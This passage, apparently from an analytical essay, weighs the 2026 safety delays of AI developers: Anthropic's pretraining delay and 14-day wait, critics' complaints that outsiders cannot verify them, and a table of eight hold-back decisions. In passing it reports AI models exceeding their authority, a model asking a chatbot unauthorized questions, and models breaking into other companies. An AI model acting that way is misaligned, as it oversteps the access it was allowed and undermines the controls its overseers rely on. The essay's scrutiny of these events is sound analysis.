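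Both men could be right, because a company can release a product weeks late while the research behind it hardly slows. In that case the delay wouldn't be worthwhile for the extra time alone. Its value would depend on what Anthropic does in those weeks, such as moving sensitive training to isolated computing clusters and reassigning technical staff to safety work. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if this work isn't satisfactory by January.

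#### The 14-day wait

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research, he projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

How often the 14-day wait recurs depends on what "advances the frontier" means. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 48 days later, on November 9. If each round of models counted and training finished at the same intervals, researchers would spend 14 of every 48 days, or 29 percent of their time, without the newest model. If only a major new generation counted, the figure might be a few percent. Anthropic's researchers could also use the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the newest model's advantage over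 it.

Even this small restraint conflicts with Anthropic's commercial plans. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A wait that slowed this process considerably would therefore be hard to maintain. Lifland welcomes the experiment partly as practice for a longer wait, which he thinks is necessary given the danger.

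### Disputes over what outsiders can check

Critics such as Tech Trenches complain that only Anthropic knows the original and new start dates. The published months, November and January, allow for a delay of anywhere from less than five weeks (November 30 to January 1) to 13 weeks (November 1 to January 31), so the only evidence that it lasted at least six weeks is the company's own statement.

Critics also noticed that Anthropic kept shipping products. Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and new versions of Fable and Mythos, which Scripps News also mentions, appeared three weeks before his second. These launches don't contradict the hold on releases, because Amodei said only that some launches had slipped. But unless Anthropic says so, outsiders can't tell whether a model is a new frontier model it is holding back or an update it is free to sell.

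Anthropic also explained the delay differently to different audiences. In the prospectus, it said it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft. In November, Amodei also cited the model's alignment. Better alignment would mainly benefit the public, but secure weights also benefit investors, who therefore had reason to approve of at least part of the cost.

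Anthropic first reported the delay in a list of risks, while it was trying to sell shares, and warned that such pauses could cost it revenue and let competitors get ahead. This early disclosure makes its account somewhat more credible, because a company inventing a sacrifice for publicity would be unlikely to present it first as a risk to investors.

Tech Trenches makes a weaker argument about timing. It observes that this year's warnings from Anthropic all came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic had four such events between the two essays: Opus 5.5, the public prospectus, the November models and the stock market listing. Of the 80 days from September 12 to November 30, 69 were within 11 days of at least one of them, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had an 86 percent chance of coming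 that close to one.

The 14-day rule exempts safety, security and alignment research, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Tech Trenches objects that nobody is known to check that Anthropic observes the wait, or to publish a log of which jobs used the new model. It also cites Amodei's own argument that self-regulation by big technology companies is never enough by itself. He made that argument to support legislation, but it applies equally well to a voluntary wait.

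The outside evaluators already inside Anthropic, whom Johnson names as METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could answer much of this criticism. Anthropic could tell one of them the planned start date of each large training run in advance and let it confirm the actual date afterwards. It could also let the evaluators inspect the record of jobs during a 14-day wait. Neither step would reveal much about how the model works. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators have so far received less access than Anthropic promised, but these checks would need only a small part of the promised access.

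Anthropic's example had led to agreement about the danger, but UA.News reports that no rival had publicly matched the six-week delay by December 3. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own essay hours after Amodei's. They proposed shared safety standards and flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Tech Trenches notes that they specified no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

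### Which arguments moved the developers

Leaving aside the policy change in February, which avoided a cost, developers made eight decisions to hold something back:

| Decision in 2026 | Did an incident at the company come first? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | None that it had disclosed | The danger, through partners and published bugs |
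| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Yes, and it prompted the pause | The incident, but not the pause |
| Anthropic suspends some tests and training, August | Yes, and it prompted the suspension | Little beyond the company's reports |
| Meta delays a Muse model, reported in September | Yes, but the connection is unclear | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses more training, September | Yes, and it prompted the pause | Very little |
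| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Yes, though internal tests prompted the decision | That the planned release did not go ahead |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon, September | Yes, but the connection is unclear | Who could use the model |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Yes, though it says this was not the cause | A delay of over a month, in the prospectus |

The developers mostly cited the danger itself. Anthropic cited attacks on the world's software and later misuse and loss of control, while OpenAI was responding to models that had exceeded their authority. Meta mentioned safety and security in general terms. These dangers vary greatly in severity. A model asking a chatbot unauthorized questions is far from a catastrophe, but it suggests that the developer's controls might also fail when more is at stake.

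None of the reported explanations relied on a legal duty. The US government restricted access to models twice that year, when it ordered Anthropic's June suspension and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but neither developer chose these restrictions. Only Anthropic openly argued from reputation. In November, Amodei said he wanted "market-like forces" to spread good practice, which assumes that a careful company attracts staff and customers. No developer defended its decision by calculating when it would recover the money, although Anthropic's computing clusters and classifiers should serve many later models.

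In seven of the eight cases, the decision followed an incident, but the incident clearly prompted the decision in only three. The timing is weaker evidence of a causal link than it seems, because all seven decisions date from August or later, and by then the summer's hacking had affected every one of these companies. Any decision they made in the autumn would have followed an incident, whatever the real reason for it. The order of events is also uncertain, since Google's models broke into other companies in May but the public found out in September.

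The eight cases aren't independent either. Three come from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and several respond to the same events. Only one of the four companies made a large sacrifice before it had disclosed an incident. Even if these four were a random sample, the share among all developers could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 81 percent.

The cases in the table are a biased sample, because companies announce the safety costs they accept and rarely mention the ones they refuse. A developer that considered a six-week delay, decided against it and released the model on schedule would not appear in it. The public record therefore makes developers look more willing to accept safety costs than they are, and nobody outside the companies can estimate by how much.
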